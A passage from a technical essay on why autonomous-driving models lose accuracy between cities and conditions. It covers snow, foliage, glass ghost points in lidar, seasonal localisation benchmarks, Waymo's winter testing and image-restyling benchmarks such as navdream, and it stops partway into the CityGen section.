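Snow also reduces grip, so careful drivers slow down and leave longer gaps. Braking from 50 km/h takes about 14 metres on dry asphalt and about 49 on packed snow, assuming friction coefficients of 0.7 and 0.2. If drivers travel at 30 km/h where a planner predicts 50, the planned position after three seconds is about 17 metres too far ahead, even if the network has recognised every object in the scene. A planner that receives the car's current speed would avoid most of this error but could still brake too late.

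### From Moscow to Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor

Researchers can study the behaviour of traffic without images. *Shifts* (Malinin, Gal and colleagues, 2021) includes 600,000 ten-second scenes from the self-driving fleet of the Russian company Yandex. A model receives the first five seconds of a scene and predicts where each vehicle will go in the next five. Its input is a grid of 128 by 128 squares, each a metre across, that shows the lanes, crossings and traffic lights around the vehicle and the positions and speeds of other road users. The grid does not show the sky, trees or the colour of the road surface.

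In the standard split, models train on 388,406 scenes from Moscow without rain, sleet or snow. The final test has one part from Moscow in the same dry weather and another from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor, Michigan, in any weather. City and precipitation therefore change together. A validation set follows the same design, with Skolkovo (on the edge of Moscow), Innopolis (a Russian town) and Modiin (in Israel).

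The table gives the average distance in metres between predicted and actual positions. Each model may propose up to five paths per vehicle, and only the closest one counts. BC and DIM are two network designs, used alone or in groups of five.

| Model | Moscow, dry | Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor | Increase | Increase in the validation cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC, single | 0.829 | 1.084 | 31% | 17% |
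| BC, group of five | 0.777 | 1.014 | 31% | 16% |
| DIM, single | 0.759 | 0.942 | 24% | 9% |
| DIM, group of five | 0.728 | 0.918 | 26% | 9% |

The gap is wider by the end of the five seconds. The error in the final position rose from 1.64 to 2.28 metres, or 39 per cent, for the group of five BC networks.

The change of appearance cannot have affected these models directly, because it was not part of their input. The larger errors must come from different roads, different behaviour or poorer tracks. Yandex's perception system produced the tracks from lidar, radar and cameras, so bad weather could still have made them less accurate. Malinin and colleagues removed scenes with onboard failures or physically impossible tracks, which limits this effect, but smaller errors in the tracks could remain.

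Precipitation is unlikely to be the main cause of the higher error in Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor. Only 2,057 of the final test scenes from the five places other than Moscow had any precipitation. Even if all of them came from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor, 79 per cent of the 9,939 scenes from those two cities would have been dry. If the new cities made no difference, the BC group's error in the other 21 per cent would have to be about 2.5 times its error in dry Moscow to produce the observed average. This estimate is rough because scenes contain different numbers of vehicles.

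Results from the validation cities support the same conclusion. About three-quarters of the validation scenes come from two Russian towns, Skolkovo and Innopolis, where errors rose only about a third to a half as much as in Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor. Roads and driving habits in the two towns are probably closer to Moscow's.

However, the figures don't isolate a transfer drop, because Malinin and colleagues trained no model in Tel Aviv or Ann Arbor, and those cities may simply be harder to predict. Yandex also picked more scenes in which its own system made mistakes, and more from places where its cars drove less often. The results don't measure the effect of snow on the ground either, because the weather label covers only precipitation. At least 45 per cent of the dry Moscow training scenes date from winter, when snow may well have been on the streets.

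A different split of the same dataset could separate the effects of weather and city. The dataset has 3,669 test scenes from Moscow with rain, sleet or snow, which the standard split leaves unused. Testing on these would change the weather but not the city, and testing on only the dry scenes from Ann Arbor would change the city but not the weather. Researchers still use the version that combines both changes. *Forecasting the Past* (2026), a paper on detecting when a prediction model has met unfamiliar conditions, uses Shifts as its example of an environmental change and a second dataset for changes in motion. But a change in the environment affects a model that receives only maps and tracks largely by changing motion.

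### Waymo's winter of 2025–26

Robotaxi companies have to handle all these effects at once, and they publish far less than researchers do. Waymo claims to have driven tens of thousands of miles in snow, mainly in upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada. It says its software can distinguish snow, slush and ice from ordinary road surface, and that the car adjusts its speed, acceleration and braking when it detects less grip. Waymo also tests on closed courses, where it can deliberately make a car lose traction on ice, but it gives no error rates for any of this work.

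During the winter of 2025–26, Waymo tested in several northern cities. Hunt (2026) reported in PhillyVoice that the company had begun in Philadelphia with human drivers in the summer and moved in December to automated driving with a person at the wheel. In March, Waymo released footage from six places. The Philadelphia clip shows a freshly ploughed street with a dusting of snow, and those from New York, Denver and Detroit show harder conditions. Footage selected by the company can show that its cars managed certain streets, but not how often they failed on others.

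Denver had a warm, dry winter, which left Waymo with less snow to test in. Waymo said its whole fleet learns from what any one vehicle encounters, including snowstorms in Minneapolis (Fish, 2026, *Despite not-so-snowy winter, Waymo still steering toward 2026 Denver rollout*). Such transfer between cities is plausible for falling snow, slush and grip, which follow the same physics everywhere, but less so for snowbanks and closed lanes, which depend on how a city ploughs.

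Waymo's list of winter changes supports that distinction. The company told Hunt that it was learning how each city responds to snow, including road maintenance, closures and changes to public transport. It was also adjusting charging for freezing temperatures and refining where its cars drop passengers when snow is piled at the kerb. Waymo says its cars can already identify snowbanks and drive around them, so the remaining work on drop-offs concerns where to stop. For now, a passenger who arrives at a snowbank can tap a button to make the car pull further ahead.

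Waymo opened its Denver service to selected members of the public on 1 September 2026 (Prentzel, 2026, *Waymo will offer public rides in Denver starting Tuesday*). City officials later counted 60 vehicles in an area of 50 square miles, according to Denver7's *State law leaves Denver with little control over driverless cars*. Police had dealt with four minor crashes since Waymo began driving in the city and did not consider Waymo at fault in any of them. These figures don't distinguish snowy days from dry ones.

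Waymo was still testing its cars in snow and winter conditions in late November, according to the L.A. Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). As of December 2026, there appears to be no public report of a driverless Waymo carrying paying passengers through snow. Denver's first snow usually falls in October, so such a ride may have happened without being reported. Or Waymo may have kept its cars off the road, as it did in San Francisco in late November before heavy rain and flooding. Waymo hasn't published the figures outsiders would need to judge the service: how many hours it ran in snow, how many hours it was suspended, and how often cars got stuck or needed help compared with dry days on the same streets.

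### Detroit

Detroit may provide a comparison between cars with lidar and cars without it. *Waymo begins fully autonomous testing in Detroit, other northern cities* (2026) reports that Waymo began testing there with people at the wheel in November 2025 and removed them in October 2026. The company plans to carry employees first and has given no date for public rides. Sam Abuelsamid, an analyst at the research firm Telemetry, expects a limited service by the end of the year and a general opening early in 2027. Waymo's new van, the Ojai, carries its sixth-generation cameras, lidar and radar, which the company designed for harsher weather.

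Tesla began testing its Cybercab, a two-seat robotaxi, on roads around Detroit in early November, according to WJR's *Tesla Cybercabs Join Waymo in Detroit’s Robotaxi Race* (2026). The production model has no steering wheel or pedals, but the roughly two dozen test cars have temporary steering wheels and human drivers, according to The Machine Record's *Tesla began testing approximately two dozen Cybercab robotaxis on public roads* (2026). Tesla has not announced when it will carry the public in Detroit.

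WJR's *Can Robotaxis Handle Michigan Winters?* (2026) presents a contest between Tesla's cheaper camera-only system and Waymo's system, which uses three types of sensor. Cameras avoid the false lidar points that snowflakes produce, but Yang and Bos's results suggest that those points are manageable. A camera-only car has more difficulty on a white street under a white sky, where a snowbank barely shows in the image but lidar can still measure its shape. Testing both systems in the same city over one winter would hold the climate constant, but the companies also differ in software, maps and driving style, so a better record for one would not by itself show which sensors work best in snow.

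## Trees through the year and building materials

Boston's deciduous trees are bare for five or six months of the year, so its streets look different in winter and summer even without snow. A network trained there for a full year learns from both leafy and bare streets, while one trained in mostly evergreen Singapore learns only from leafy ones. Based on foliage alone, moving from Boston to Singapore should therefore be easier than the reverse, but the LAW planner failed when moved from Boston to Singapore.

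### Leaves in a camera image

A green leaf reflects about 5 per cent of red and blue light and 10 to 15 per cent of green. In autumn its chlorophyll breaks down, and it reflects much more red. Once the leaves fall, the camera records whatever is behind the tree. This is often bright sky, which may cause the camera to shorten its exposure and make the road darker in the image.

Under a leafy tree, sunlight reaches the road in patches that can easily be six times as bright as the shade around them. White paint reflects about six times as much light as asphalt, so sunlit asphalt can look as bright in a camera image as a shaded lane marking. The patches also move with the wind. Streets lined with evergreens have them all year, while deciduous trees cast only thin shadows after their leaves fall.

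Leaves also hide things. If they fill a tree's crown at random, the share of sightlines that pass through $d$ metres of it is

$$P(d) = e^{-G u d}$$

where $u$ is the leaf area in each cubic metre of crown and $G$ is the share of that area that faces the viewer, about one half for leaves at random angles. With 1 square metre of leaf per cubic metre, only 14 per cent of sightlines get through a crown 4 metres deep. If the bare twigs and branches have 0.15 square metres per cubic metre, 74 per cent get through in winter. A sign that a camera can read in February may be illegible in June. Street trees mostly hide signs and traffic lights, because their crowns start above head height, while hedges and low branches hide pedestrians.

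### Leaves in a lidar scan

Chlorophyll absorbs visible light but hardly any near-infrared. A leaf reflects about half the light from a 905-nanometre laser and perhaps 30 per cent at 1550 nanometres, where water in the leaf absorbs more. A hedge that looks dark in a camera image is therefore a good lidar target.

Bark also reflects near-infrared fairly well, so a tree's lidar intensity may not change much when the leaves fall. *LiDAR-as-Camera for End-to-End Driving* (2022), an Estonian study of a driving network that uses lidar images, shows one place in summer, autumn and winter. Vegetation had a surprisingly similar intensity in all three seasons, while the road surface changed clearly. The comparison is visual and includes no measurements.

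Lidar measures a different tree shape in summer than in winter. In summer, most laser pulses stop in the outer leaves, and in winter many reach the trunk or the wall behind the tree. Part of a beam a few centimetres wide can also hit a leaf while the rest continues to the wall, producing two weaker echoes. If the lidar records only one of them, it misses either the leaf or the wall.

Two studies outside cities also describe how foliage changes lidar scans. *FLORA* (2026), which estimates tree height and timber volume from lidar, cites earlier work reporting that forest scans without leaves have more of their points in the lower canopy, mainly among deciduous trees. *Low Cost, High Efficiency* (2026) reports that full foliage makes it much harder to recognise a place in a vineyard from a lidar scan. When growers strip leaves before the harvest, the rows become closer to their winter shape.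 A city street should change less, because its buildings keep their shape all year.

### The same streets with and without leaves

Some of the clearest evidence on cameras comes from Pittsburgh, where a car with two cameras drove an 8.5-kilometre route through central and suburban areas over 12 months. *A Cross-Season Correspondence Dataset for Robust Semantic Segmentation* (2019) lists the light and foliage on each drive. *Benchmarking 6DOF Outdoor Visual Localization in Changing Conditions* (2017) used these recordings to test localisation, working out a camera's position by comparing its image with a stored map. The map came from a drive when the trees had no leaves. The table gives the percentage of images that each method placed within 25 centimetres and within 5 metres of the true position, with limits on the error in direction as well.

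| Method | Leaves, 25 cm | No leaves, 25 cm | Leaves, 5 m | No leaves, 5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active Search | 28.8 | 52.5 | 35.9 | 66.7 |
| DenseVLAD | 13.2 | 17.8 | 82.3 | 91.3 |
| NetVLAD | 10.4 | 11.8 | 80.1 | 82.0 |
| Active Search with image sequences | 86.6 | 77.6 | 99.3 | 99.8 |

Active Search matches small details such as corners, and foliage nearly halved its success rate. NetVLAD compares whole images, so its success rate fell only slightly, but it rarely gave a precise position. The snowy drive in the dataset was leafless, so snow doesn't explain the lower scores on leafy drives. Active Search had its lowest score, 25.1 per cent within 25 centimetres, on autumn drives with some leaves left, but at least two of those drives also had a low sun.

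These figures don't measure a transfer drop, because nobody tested the leafy drives against a leafy map. Leaves may be hard to match in any season because they move and look alike, and results by district suggest that they are. Across all conditions, Active Search placed 55.2 per cent of images within 25 centimetres in urban areas and 12.7 per cent in parks.

The loss in leafy conditions disappeared with sequences of images. A car always records a sequence, so tests on single images overstate how much of a problem foliage would be on the road. However, the sequence version mostly had the true distances and angles between the images, so its scores are an upper bound.

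In Oxford, results on the same benchmark differed little between seasons. Active Search placed 95.5 per cent of images within 5 metres on an overcast summer drive and 93.8 per cent on an overcast winter one. The study's explanation is that façades fill most of the images. Light had a much larger effect than season. Direct sunlight, which overexposed some images, lowered the result to 69.1 per cent, and night lowered it to 3.4 per cent.

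In *4Seasons*, Wenzel, Yang and colleagues (2023) tested newer methods on repeated drives around Munich. The best one placed 68.6 per cent of images within 10 centimetres around an industrial area, but only 8.0 per cent in the countryside. They blame the countryside result on scenery that looks much the same from place to place. Leaves were not the problem, because the countryside test drive took place in snowy January weather.

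Wenzel and colleagues also found that sunshine could help a camera track the car's own movement. One method, ORB-SLAM3 with two cameras, reached medium precision on 65 per cent of road segments on a sunny drive and 24 per cent on a cloudy one. They think that shadows gave the method more detail to track on the road. But the sunny drive was on a March afternoon and the cloudy one on a May evening, so the foliage and overall brightness probably differed too.

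None of these tests measures how leaves affect the detection of cars or pedestrians. *Ithaca365* includes object labels from repeated drives, but it groups its scores by sun, cloud, rain, snow and night. According to *Memorize What Matters* (2024), the drives ran from August 2021 to March 2022. That study selected ten drives between mid-November and mid-January, when the deciduous trees would have been mostly bare, and seven of the ten were cloudy. Comparing cloudy drives from that period with cloudy drives from August or September would largely isolate the effect of leaves. *Boreas* (2022), a year of drives along one route in Toronto, could support a similar test for localisation.

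### Newer methods on a Norwegian railway

Researchers still test place recognition across seasons on Nordland, which consists of film from the front of a train on the same 729-kilometre route in each season. Place recognition means finding the stored image that shows the same place as a new one. *DisPlace* (2026) gives the percentage of images for which the first match was correct. These are the results with summer images as the map:

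| Method | Autumn | Spring | Winter |
|---|---|---|---|
| MixVPR | 78.3 | 72.0 | 53.1 |
| SALAD | 78.4 | 73.4 | 61.5 |
| MegaLoc | 79.6 | 75.1 | 70.0 |

MixVPR is the oldest of the three methods and MegaLoc is the newest. The gap between autumn and winter scores has shrunk from 25 points to 10, while the autumn score has hardly changed.

MegaLoc recognised 87.9 per cent of winter images but only 75.9 per cent of summer ones when spring images served as the map. Leaves could explain the lower summer figure, but so could the snow-free ground, since some snow probably remained in spring.

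The failures in autumn may have little to do with the season, because some scenes may be impossible to tell apart at any time of year. *One Channel to Rule Them All* (2026) removes tunnels and stretches where the train stands still before testing on Nordland. Nordland has only one journey per season, so nobody can use it to measure how often a method fails when the images and the map are both from summer.

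Nordland scores also depend on how close a match must be to count. *AdaptVPR* (2026) accepts an error of ten frames in one version of the test and one frame in another. *Flexible and Efficient Spatio-Temporal Transformer for Sequential Visual Place Recognition* (2025) calls Nordland an easy dataset and reports that methods that compare sequences achieve near-perfect results on it. As in Pittsburgh, the seasonal loss mainly affects methods that work from single images.

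### Lidar through a year in the forest

In *One year in a forest*, Boxan, Lauzon and colleagues (2026) drove a robot through a forest in Quebec for a year and used 64 kilometres of recordings to compare how accurately lidar, radar and camera methods tracked the distance travelled. The median error of the steadiest lidar method stayed below 0.6 per cent in summer, autumn and winter. Two of the three camera methods were clearly less accurate in autumn and winter than in summer.

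Leaf fall can't explain most of the cameras' performance loss, because conifers lined much of the route. The ground may have contributed, because a baseline method that used only wheel and motion sensors also got worse. Its median error rose from below 0.9 per cent in summer to 1.8 per cent in autumn and winter.

The lidar methods could also locate the robot on a map made in another season. Camera methods often failed at this, but they failed within a single season too, so the change of season wasn't the only cause. Boxan and colleagues attribute lidar's consistent performance to dense scans that captured treetops, which kept their shape. Singapore's evergreen trees should give lidar similarly stable landmarks, apart from growth and pruning. The forest results don't show how well lidar would work on a street where every tree loses its leaves.

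### Recognising vegetation in another region

A network may still recognise a tree as vegetation even if it can't tell which street the tree is on. Sanchez and colleagues report separate vegetation scores for lidar networks trained in one region and tested in another. The networks did not use intensity, so they had to recognise trees by shape. The table shows intersection over union for one of them, SPVCNN, tested on nuScenes after training on either nuScenes or SemanticKITTI, a German dataset.

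| Class | Trained on nuScenes | Trained in Germany | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 95.0 | 88.3 | 6.7 |
| Buildings and other structures | 84.6 | 75.0 | 9.6 |
| Vegetation | 83.4 | 72.4 | 11.0 |
| Pavement | 69.4 | 39.6 | 29.8 |
| Pedestrians | 69.9 | 27.3 | 42.6 |
| Grass and soil | 71.8 | 24.7 | 47.1 |

The network trained in Germany kept most of its vegetation score when tested on nuScenes, although its training scenes contained no tropical trees. Its pedestrian score dropped almost four times as much. The network trained on nuScenes scored 81.0 for vegetation in Germany, compared with 87.7 for the network trained there.

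Differences in sensors and labels also contribute to the drops. The number of laser lines probably matters little for vegetation, because SPVCNN's score fell only from 87.7 to 87.3 when the researchers deleted every second line from the German scans. Labels may matter more for grass and soil, since the labelled boundary between a verge and a pavement can differ between the two datasets. The size of the drop also varied between networks. Cylinder3D lost 24 points on vegetation when trained on the German data, although it had the highest overall score of the established networks when trained and tested on nuScenes.

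Losses are larger on other datasets, though these lack a local reference. SPVCNN scored 65.8 for vegetation on the Chinese campus and 53.4 on PandaSet, which is from California. It also scored 53.4 for vehicles on PandaSet, so unfamiliar trees were not the only problem.

### Glass and polished metal

Clean glass, unlike a rough wall, reflects part of a laser pulse like a mirror and lets most of the rest through. *GRAR* (2026), a method for cleaning up scans of buildings, distinguishes three kinds of resulting points: those on the glass, those on objects inside the building, and those on mirror images of things in the street. If none of these echoes is strong enough to detect, the lidar records a hole in the façade.

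These mirror images arise in the same way as those on a wet road. If the pulse travels 10 metres to a shop window and then 5 metres to a parked car, the lidar places the car 15 metres away, inside the shop. The echo strikes the glass again on its way back, so a pane that reflects a share $r$ of the light weakens it by $r^2$. Since echoes also weaken with the square of the distance, the longest path on which the lidar can still detect the mirror image is

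$$R_{ghost} = r\,R_0$$

where $R_0$ is the lidar's range for the same object in direct view. If $R_0$ is 200 metres, the limits are roughly as follows:

| Surface | Share reflected | Longest path to a ghost point |
|---|---|---|
| Clear pane, pulse head-on | 8% | 16 m |
| Clear pane, pulse at 60° from head-on | 16% | 32 m |
| Clear pane, pulse at 80° from head-on | 54% | 108 m |
| Polished steel, pulse head-on | 65% | 130 m |

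The pulse hits shopfronts far ahead on the same street at a shallow angle, so even ordinary glass can produce distant ghosts. *GRAR* notes that modern buildings widely use low-emissivity glass, which has a thin coating to keep heat in or out. Many of these coatings reflect much more near-infrared light than clear glass does, which would allow ghosts to appear at longer range.

A parked car's reflection in glass appears in the same place wherever the lidar is. Comparing several scans therefore doesn't reveal that it is false, as it would for a snowflake, which appears in only one scan. Most of these false objects appear to be inside buildings, so a system could discard them by ignoring everything beyond the mapped road. Glass bus shelters and glass fronts at the end of a street are harder to handle, because the self-driving car's own reflection can seem to drive towards it.

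*Mapping with Reflection* (2019) reports that reflected points, or ghosts, seriously degrade lidar maps. Its method detects the glass, partly from pulses that return two echoes, then moves the ghost points to where the real objects are. *GRAR* removes the ghost points instead, and works on scans from a stationary scanner rather than a moving car. *Analyzing Infrastructure LiDAR Placement with Realistic LiDAR Simulation Library* (2022) simulates ghosts by turning half of the points on a glossy wall into mirror images, a share that was chosen rather than measured. None of these studies shows how many real vehicles a detector misses, or how many false ones it reports, because of glass.

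Glass buildings can also cause glare in cameras, even when the car is driving away from the sun. When the sun is a million times as bright as the road, a clear pane that reflects 8 per cent of the light produces a reflection 80,000 times as bright as the road.

### Brick, concrete and red soil

The values below are typical for dry surfaces, but individual surfaces vary widely.

| Surface | Blue light reflected | Red light reflected | Near-infrared reflected (905 nm) |
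|---|---|---|---|
| Green leaf | 5% | 5% | 50% |
| Asphalt | 10% | 10% | 15% |
| Red brick | 10% | 25% | 40% |
| Red soil | 5% | 25% | 35% |
| Pale concrete | 30% | 35% | 40% |
| White render | 70% | 75% | 80% |

A brick wall reflects five times as much red light as a hedge, so a camera can easily distinguish them. In the near-infrared they are almost equally bright, so a lidar can distinguish them mainly by shape. A network trained with lidar intensity in a city where most walls have white render may learn that walls are brighter than hedges, which isn't true of brick.

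White lane paint has a contrast of about 0.26 on pale concrete, compared with 0.71 on asphalt. Red dust on the paint can lower the contrast further.

Large areas of one colour can also change the colour of everything else in the picture. A simple way to correct colours is to assume that the scene's average is grey. If half the image is red soil and half is asphalt, the average reflectance is 17.5 per cent in red and 7.5 per cent in blue. Correcting that average to grey reduces red to 43 per cent of its original strength relative to blue, which makes the grey asphalt bluish. Modern cameras use better methods, but the images a network receives may still show the same grey car in slightly different colours in two cities.

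### Testing building materials on their own

None of these studies isolates building materials as a cause of a performance drop between cities, so any ranking of materials against light, weather or road layout would be a guess. The ghost points and contrast calculations show how materials could matter, but the lidar scores for buildings also depend on shape, sensors and labels.

A fair test of building materials could use one car in one city. Researchers would choose brick streets and glass streets with similar widths, building heights, trees and traffic, and record them in dry weather at the same sun elevation. They would train one model on each group with equal amounts of data, then test both on glass streets not used in training. The transfer drop would be the glass-trained model's score minus the brick-trained model's score. They would also run the test in the other direction, with several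 training runs each, to check whether the drop was larger than chance.

Streets lined with glass buildings are often in business districts, so comparing them with other streets would leave some differences in traffic. Covering a row of shop windows with matt film would reduce this problem, because it removes the mirror images without changing the rest of the street. Researchers could drive past with and without the film on the same day, and count the ghost points, missed vehicles and false detections. To test the effect of colour, they could record a street before and after owners repaint or re-clad its buildings, and use an unchanged street nearby to account for differences in light and traffic.

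## The same streets in a different style: the navdream and CityGen experiments

Researchers can't control the weather, and repainting buildings is slow, so they edit driving recordings instead. They give a picture from a car's camera to a generative image model, a network that creates or edits pictures from a text description, and ask for the same street in heavy rain or at sunset. If the edit works as intended, the kerbs, lanes and vehicles stay where they were, so only the street's appearance changes and the correct path stays the same.

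### Ten styles for 2,304 scenes

Wang and colleagues used this idea in *The Constant Eye* to build a benchmark called navdream. They took 2,304 scenes from the test set of NAVSIM, the benchmark with recordings from four cities, and redrew each one in ten styles with an image model called Flux. Each scene has pictures from three cameras, so this produced 69,120 new images.

Three of the styles are weather conditions (heavy snow, heavy rain and light dust) and three are lighting conditions (dawn, dusk and dappled light). The dusk instruction specifies warm, low-angle light and long shadows, and the dappled light instruction specifies the pattern that leaves cast on the ground. The other four are a vintage photograph, a toy-like computer rendering, motion blur and digital noise.

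As in other NAVSIM tests, the planner sees a single moment and proposes a path for the next four seconds, which *Driving on Memory* (2026) describes in its own tests of the benchmark. An extended version of the NAVSIM score then rates the path:

$$\text{score} = S_{collision}\, S_{road}\, S_{direction}\, S_{lights} \times \frac{\sum_m w_m S_m}{\sum_m w_m}$$

The first four terms penalise at-fault collisions, leaving the road, driving in the wrong direction and running a red light. Because they multiply everything else, a path that leaves the road scores zero for that scene however smooth it is. The last term is a weighted average of progress, lane keeping, comfort and the time left before a possible collision. A penalty does not apply if the human driver broke the same rule in the same scene.

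Wang and colleagues used 40 per cent of the scenes and five of the styles to train a comparison model. They tested every planner on the other 60 per cent of scenes, about 1,400, in the other five styles. So none of the planners had seen the test styles during training, even those trained on restyled images.

### How much three planners lost

Of the three planners, LTF, a camera-only variant of TransFuser, predicts one path directly. DiffusionDrive adds noise to 20 typical paths and refines the results. GTRS-Dense rates a large fixed set of paths and picks the best. The table gives each planner's score on the original images and on the restyled ones.

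| Planner | Ordinary training | With five other styles added | With a frozen DINOv3 encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| LTF | 84.5 → 76.0 | 85.2 → 81.9 | 85.7 → 84.8 |
| DiffusionDrive | 87.3 → 80.4 | 86.6 → 82.0 | 87.3 → 86.7 |
| GTRS-Dense | 87.9 → 82.9 | 87.9 → 85.2 | 87.8 → 87.2 |

With ordinary training, the planners lost between 5 and 8.5 points. Training on five other styles reduced this drop by a third to a half for DiffusionDrive and GTRS-Dense, and by more for LTF.

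LTF mainly left the road more often, with the share of scenes penalised for this rising from 7.6 to 12.5 per cent. GTRS-Dense stayed on the road more reliably but became slower, and its progress score fell from 81.8 to 75.9. In one restyled scene it planned almost no movement. Multiplying the averages of the four penalty terms gives a rough estimate of their share in each drop, which is nearly all of LTF's but only about three-fifths of GTRS-Dense's.

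Scores for obeying traffic lights barely changed for any planner, although real glare can hide a light completely. The instructions for dawn and dusk don't include glare, and Flux edits finished pictures, so it doesn't reproduce how a low sun saturates a sensor and forces a shorter exposure. Real low sun could therefore lower scores more than these styles do.

### The frozen encoder

The last column of the table gives the results when Wang and colleagues replaced each planner's own encoder with a frozen DINOv3, an image network trained without labels on a very large collection of images. These planners lost less than a point, even though they never trained on restyled images.

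A loss that small may be due to chance. *SUV* (2026) reports that another planner's scores on NAVSIM had a standard deviation of about 18 points from scene to scene, which gives an average over 1,400 scenes a standard error of about 0.5 points. Testing the same scenes in both styles makes the comparison more precise, but Wang and colleagues don't report by how much. The losses of 5 to 8.5 points are far too large to be due to chance.

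In navdream, DINOv3 raised scores on restyled images by 4.3 to 8.8 points but changed those on original images by only −0.1 to +1.2, so it is not simply a better encoder for all images. Better image features can also help a planner on familiar streets, though. In *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained the encoders of three planners to imitate a large pretrained network and gained 5.4 to 10.9 points on ordinary NAVSIM images.

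Performance on restyled images depended heavily on keeping the encoder frozen. Wang and colleagues trained LTF with a smaller version of DINOv3, once with the encoder frozen and once with it adjusted along with the planner. Both versions scored 86.4 on the original images. On restyled ones, the frozen version fell to 84.5 and the adjusted one to 79.9, a loss almost as large as DiffusionDrive's with its ordinary encoder. Training on driving images seems to make the encoder rely on details that are useful only in familiar light and weather. Encoder size may also matter, since the small frozen version lost 1.9 points and the large one lost 0.9.

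DINOv3's training images almost certainly included snow, rain and sunsets, though not in recordings paired with a human driver's path, so these conditions were "unseen" only as driving data. The result therefore shows that a planner can gain tolerance of these conditions from an encoder trained on images of them, without any driving data from them. It doesn't show that the encoder would work in a condition absent from its training images.

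Freezing a general-purpose encoder helped much less when the city itself changed. In the tests between Boston and Singapore, a planner with a frozen encoder pretrained on everyday photographs had nearly ten times as much error in the city it wasn't trained on. These tests used different encoders and planners, but the result would make sense if much of the drop in performance came from something other than appearance.

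### What restyled images leave out

Four of the ten styles have little to do with a city's climate. The toy rendering doesn't resemble any real city, and noise and motion blur depend on the camera, although they get worse in dim light. Wang and colleagues don't name the five test styles or give a score for each. At least one must show weather or light, because only four of the ten styles show anything else. LTF's average loss of 8.5 points could mean 8.5 in every style, or 20 points each in the toy rendering and digital noise and less than 1 in each of three kinds of real weather. None of the ten styles shows fog, overhead tropical sun or different building materials.

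Snow also calls for slower driving, but navdream still scores progress by dry-day standards. If heavy snow was among the test styles, some of GTRS-Dense's lost progress could be sensible caution. The version with DINOv3 kept its pace, scoring 82.2 for progress before restyling and 82.4 after, which scores well here but would be dangerous on real snow. *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study that restyled a simulator's images, left out edits that would change the correct action, such as adding snow.

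Because Flux starts from a clear picture, the restyled image can also show a distant car that would vanish in a real snowstorm. The small performance loss with DINOv3 suggests that the restyled images kept nearly everything the planners needed, because a planner can't avoid a car that is no longer in the picture. Navdream therefore measures how planners react to an unfamiliar look, but hardly measures what they lose when weather hides information. On real images of fog, rain, night and snow, some of the performance loss remained even after training on those conditions.

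The same result also suggests that Flux rarely moved a kerb or added a vehicle. Wang and colleagues call such geometric changes negligible but give no measurement. If they were common, paths planned from the edited pictures would often fail on the original map with any encoder, but the loss was under a point.

Older editors were less reliable. Baresi and colleagues compared three editing methods and found that 52 to 99 per cent of the images kept the shape of the road, depending on the method. The best method copied the road from the original and redrew only its surroundings. *AutoWeather4D* (2026), which presents its own weather editor for driving videos, shows that newer editors still make mistakes. One competing editor added parts of buildings that weren't in the original, and others left hard shadows that didn't match the new weather. A planner that fails on a dusk scene with midday shadows,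 which couldn't occur in any city, may still do well at real dusk.

Baresi and colleagues found some evidence of this problem. People rated the images from one of the three methods as less realistic than those from the other two, and those less realistic images caused the most failures in simulated lane keeping. They were also the furthest from the training images, so the study doesn't show whether the planners failed because the images were unrealistic or because they were unfamiliar.

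*CLAP* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides a rough check on navdream with a different image editor. It used Qwen-Image-Edit to turn NAVSIM images into rain and dusk scenes, without toy renderings or noise. It then tested ReCogDrive, a planner built on a model that processes both images and text, and measured the average distance between its path and the human driver's over four seconds. Restyling raised this error from 1.01 to 1.15 metres on ordinary images and from 2.13 to 2.28 metres on difficult ones, such as roadworks. The error of the Boston-trained planner in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* rose by more in Singapore without any restyling, by 0.45 to 0.71 metres, although its path covered only three seconds.

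In *CLAP*, difficult scenes added over a metre to ReCogDrive's error, while restyling added only about 0.15 metres. This doesn't show that road layout matters more than appearance, because Zhu and colleagues picked the difficult images partly for ReCogDrive's large errors on them. The effect of restyling is also uncertain. After they adapted the planner to each location with the help of restyled images, its error on difficult images was lower in rain and dusk (1.29 metres) than in the original conditions (1.41 metres). Either the adaptation suited rain and dusk especially well, or differences of about 0.1 metres can arise by chance.

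### Why navhard doesn't measure geometry

NAVSIM also has a harder test, called navhard. With ordinary training, LTF scores 25.2 on it, DiffusionDrive 27.1 and GTRS-Dense 45.4. LTF scores 84.7 on the standard test, about 60 points more than on navhard, while a new style lowers its score by only 8.5 points. The 60-point gap may not be due to harder roads alone.

But navhard changes far more than the roads. It has 244 real scenes and 4,164 synthetic ones. *PriorEye* (2026) describes a first stage that tests planners on real images and a second that uses synthetic images to test how they cope with controlled disturbances. The synthetic images come from 3D reconstructions of the scenes, so their appearance differs too. Other road users also react to the car, which they don't in the first version of NAVSIM. *SV-WAM* attributes all planners' low scores on navhard to this second stage and its demand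 for reactive driving.

The way navhard combines the two stages lowers the scores further. LTF scored 68.9 in the first stage and 37.6 in the second, and its overall score is close to their product, about 26 per cent. A planner that scored 85 in both would score about 72 overall.

Even perfect vision doesn't bring a high score: Zhang and colleagues list 56.6 for PDM-Closed, a planner that receives the true positions of lanes and road users instead of images. DINOv3 raised the scores of LTF, DiffusionDrive and GTRS-Dense by 5.2, 6.0 and 1.3 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that researchers can now turn from appearance to changes in the structure of scenes. The navdream results give some support to this suggestion, but the low navhard scores don't, because they reflect the combined effects of unfamiliar positions, synthetic images, reactive traffic and a stricter calculation.

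### Singapore's streets in Boston's style

The planners in navdream were trained and tested in the same cities, whereas *CityGen* applies restyling to a move from Singapore to Boston. It projects the lane lines and the boxes around road users from a labelled Singapore scene into each camera's view. A diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture step by step, then fills in this outline. To set the style, the diffusion model follows captions that another model writes for unlabelled pictures of Boston. Unlike Flux, the diffusion model draws a new picture instead of editing an existing one.

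The researchers pretrained three networks on these synthetic images and then trained them on real images from Singapore. One detects objects, one labels an overhead map of the car's surroundings, and one plans a path. They repeated the experiment with captions from Singapore instead of Boston to separate the effect of Boston's style from the effect of extra synthetic images. All the results below are from Boston. NDS, the nuScenes detection score, combines AP with errors in properties such as size and orientation.

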